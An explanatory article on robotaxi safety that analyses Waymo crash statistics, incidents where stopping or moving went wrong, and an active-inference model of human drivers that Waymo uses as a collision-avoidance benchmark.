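Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. This is strong evidence that its cars were safer than the average driver in the places where they drove, although that average includes people who were drunk, distracted or driving aggressively.

The second row, which is the most relevant to giving way, shows that Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers. If cautious cars surprised the drivers behind them, Waymos should have been hit more often. The confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so there may have been no real difference, but a large increase is unlikely. The counts for pedestrians and cyclists are too small to support any conclusion.

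The study can't establish whether the assertive style is safe, because its data end in December 2024, before reports of the change. It covers only the earlier driving style, which people found too polite.

It also can't compare a timid company with a bold one, because nobody can calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

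### Why a share of crashes is not a rate

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them (62%), another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing when hit from behind | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
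| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped for a passenger to get in or out | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

The 62% figure is the share of Waymo's crashes that were rear-end crashes, not a rate per mile, so it doesn't show that Waymos are hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. The share can rise because rear-end crashes become more common or because other crashes become rarer. Suppose a human driver has ten crashes over some distance, two of them from behind, and a robot car has three over the same distance, also with two from behind. The share is 20% for the human driver and 67% for the robot car, although both were hit from behind equally often.

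In Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymos were hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers, even though this accounted for 20% of Waymo's crashes and only 11% of human drivers' crashes. Comparing only those shares would make Waymos look nearly twice as prone to being hit from behind.

Understanding AI estimates that Waymo's cars drove at least 100 million miles in those seven months, so their six crashes while yielding amount to at most about one per 17 million miles. To judge whether that rate is high, researchers would need to know how often human drivers are hit while yielding on similar streets, in crashes of the same severity. The IIHS rates aren't comparable because they include many milder crashes.

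The six cases are also a poor guide to the overall effect of yielding. They leave out every crash that the car avoided by yielding, and any rear-end crash caused by the car braking unnecessarily for some other reason. Since all 78 crashes came after the change of style, they can't show whether such crashes became more or less common.

Waymo's own totals offer a rough check on whether the assertive style made its cars more dangerous. By the end of 2025, the cars had driven 170 million miles, around 120 million of them that year, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. If the style had made the cars drastically more dangerous, these totals should have been worse. They could easily hide a smaller effect, because the style changed partway through the year while Waymo was also expanding and making other software updates.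 A proper test would compare crashes per mile on the same streets just before and just after an update.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars did contribute to a serious crash, they had almost always been too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a San Francisco freeway it wasn't qualified to use. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but an SUV swerving past hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

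In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes for a dog, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In Palo Alto, a Waymo stopped partway across a crosswalk for a cyclist running a red light, and the cyclist ran into its side. The cyclist might have passed behind the car if it had kept moving.

These examples don't mean that cars should always keep going. In 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car stopped on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. Two years later, a Waymo in Arizona ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while the car was moving, and stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes. To avoid both mistakes, a car needs to know how stopping or moving will affect the people around it.

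In one serious case, though, the car may not have been cautious enough. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The company said the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph. The car was within the speed limit, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly with children nearby. According to Teoh and colleagues, the child had minor injuries and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

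Stationary cars can also obstruct a whole neighbourhood. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. As they left, Waymos blocked intersections and delayed some people for over three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks. A car that waits for a clear path is badly suited to such a crowd, but one that pushed through could be much worse. It may be better to keep robotaxis away from the area.

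Regulators have begun to treat obstruction by automated vehicles as a safety matter. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reported in August 2026 that the US road safety regulator had found a "clear pattern" of these vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Waymo had also recalled about 3,900 cars over problems with construction zones. Bolder negotiating would not help when a car meets an ambulance or a police officer directing traffic. They should nearly always have priority, so the car has to recognise them and get out of the way.

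### Modelling drivers as minimising surprise

A car that brakes for no apparent reason or pushes in out of turn violates someone's expectations. Most of these violations don't appear in crash counts because people usually avoid a collision. A model of how drivers form expectations, and what they do when those expectations fail, could help measure the violations.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, models how human drivers avoid collisions. Four of the seven researchers worked at Waymo and the rest at Delft University of Technology. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep their experiences close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to stay in lane, keep moving and not crash.

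The simulated driver starts by estimating where another vehicle is and how fast it is moving. It can't measure these directly, so it uses the vehicle's apparent size and how quickly that size is growing. For a vehicle of width W at distance d, closing at speed v, the apparent size grows at roughly

W × v ÷ d²

A car 1.8 m wide and closing at 2 m/s appears to grow four times as fast at 30 m as at 60 m. The simulated driver doesn't detect growth below a certain rate, so it can miss the early stages of braking by a car far ahead.

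Next, the simulated driver generates many paths the other vehicle might take. It gives more weight to those that follow the rules of the road, such as staying in lane or yielding when required. If the other vehicle starts to break a rule, the simulated driver stops assuming it will obey and considers a wider range of paths.

The simulated driver then checks how well its plan would turn out across these imagined futures. The worse the expected result, the larger the surprise. Surprise adds up over time, and when the total reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. It compares a limited number of braking and steering options and picks the one that best balances avoiding a crash, staying in lane, keeping its speed and not braking or steering too hard.

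In one simulation, a car ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan. Moving its foot to the brake took 0.2 seconds, for a total reaction time of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model to match how people responded to a car braking ahead and to an oncoming car drifting across the road. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a third situation, in which a car turned right at a red light without yielding. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. Both the model and the people mostly avoided a crash when the turning car had stopped first, but often crashed when it had not.

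When the researchers also removed the assumption that others follow the rules, the simulated driver reacted sooner to the turning car and avoided nearly every crash. But in ordinary traffic it became unrealistically timid, because it had to prepare for everything that every nearby vehicle could physically do. People who trust others to follow the rules can drive at a reasonable pace, but they react more slowly when someone breaks one.

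This suggests that a robot car should be assertive only when the rules give it the turn. Other drivers already expect it to go then, so it can go promptly. Taking another driver's turn creates a conflict when that driver is least prepared to react.

### What the surprise measure can judge

Waymo (2026) calls its version of the model ReD, short for Reference Driver, and uses it as a benchmark for how well its own cars avoid crashes. An earlier model estimated when an attentive driver would react. ReD also predicts whether they would brake, swerve or do both, and can represent a driver who anticipates trouble and avoids it early. No one has to label each case by hand, so Waymo could run ReD on thousands of scenarios. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check the benchmark it helped develop.

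A robot car could outperform the benchmark model without driving as well as it should. Waymo describes the model as a careful and competent driver, but Schumann and colleagues adjusted it to behave like people in experiments, many of whom crashed. When an oncoming car drifted across at a medium angle, the model crashed in 82% of runs. Having it evaluate ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%.

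"Surprise" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It measures how badly a driver's plan is now expected to turn out, so a car that unexpectedly gives way might score very low. This measure is reasonable for judging danger, but it would miss the confusion and extra effort that drivers reported in the merging study, where most encounters ended without a crash.

Within those limits, the model could help judge the six crashes in which someone hit a yielding Waymo from behind. Researchers could reconstruct each crash and put the simulated driver in the following car. If the simulated driver usually stopped in time, an attentive driver could probably have handled the Waymo's braking. If it usually crashed too, the Waymo had yielded too abruptly. The model is less suited to cases where two vehicles compete to go first at a crossing, because the other vehicle in Schumann and colleagues'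 tests did not respond to the driver's actions.
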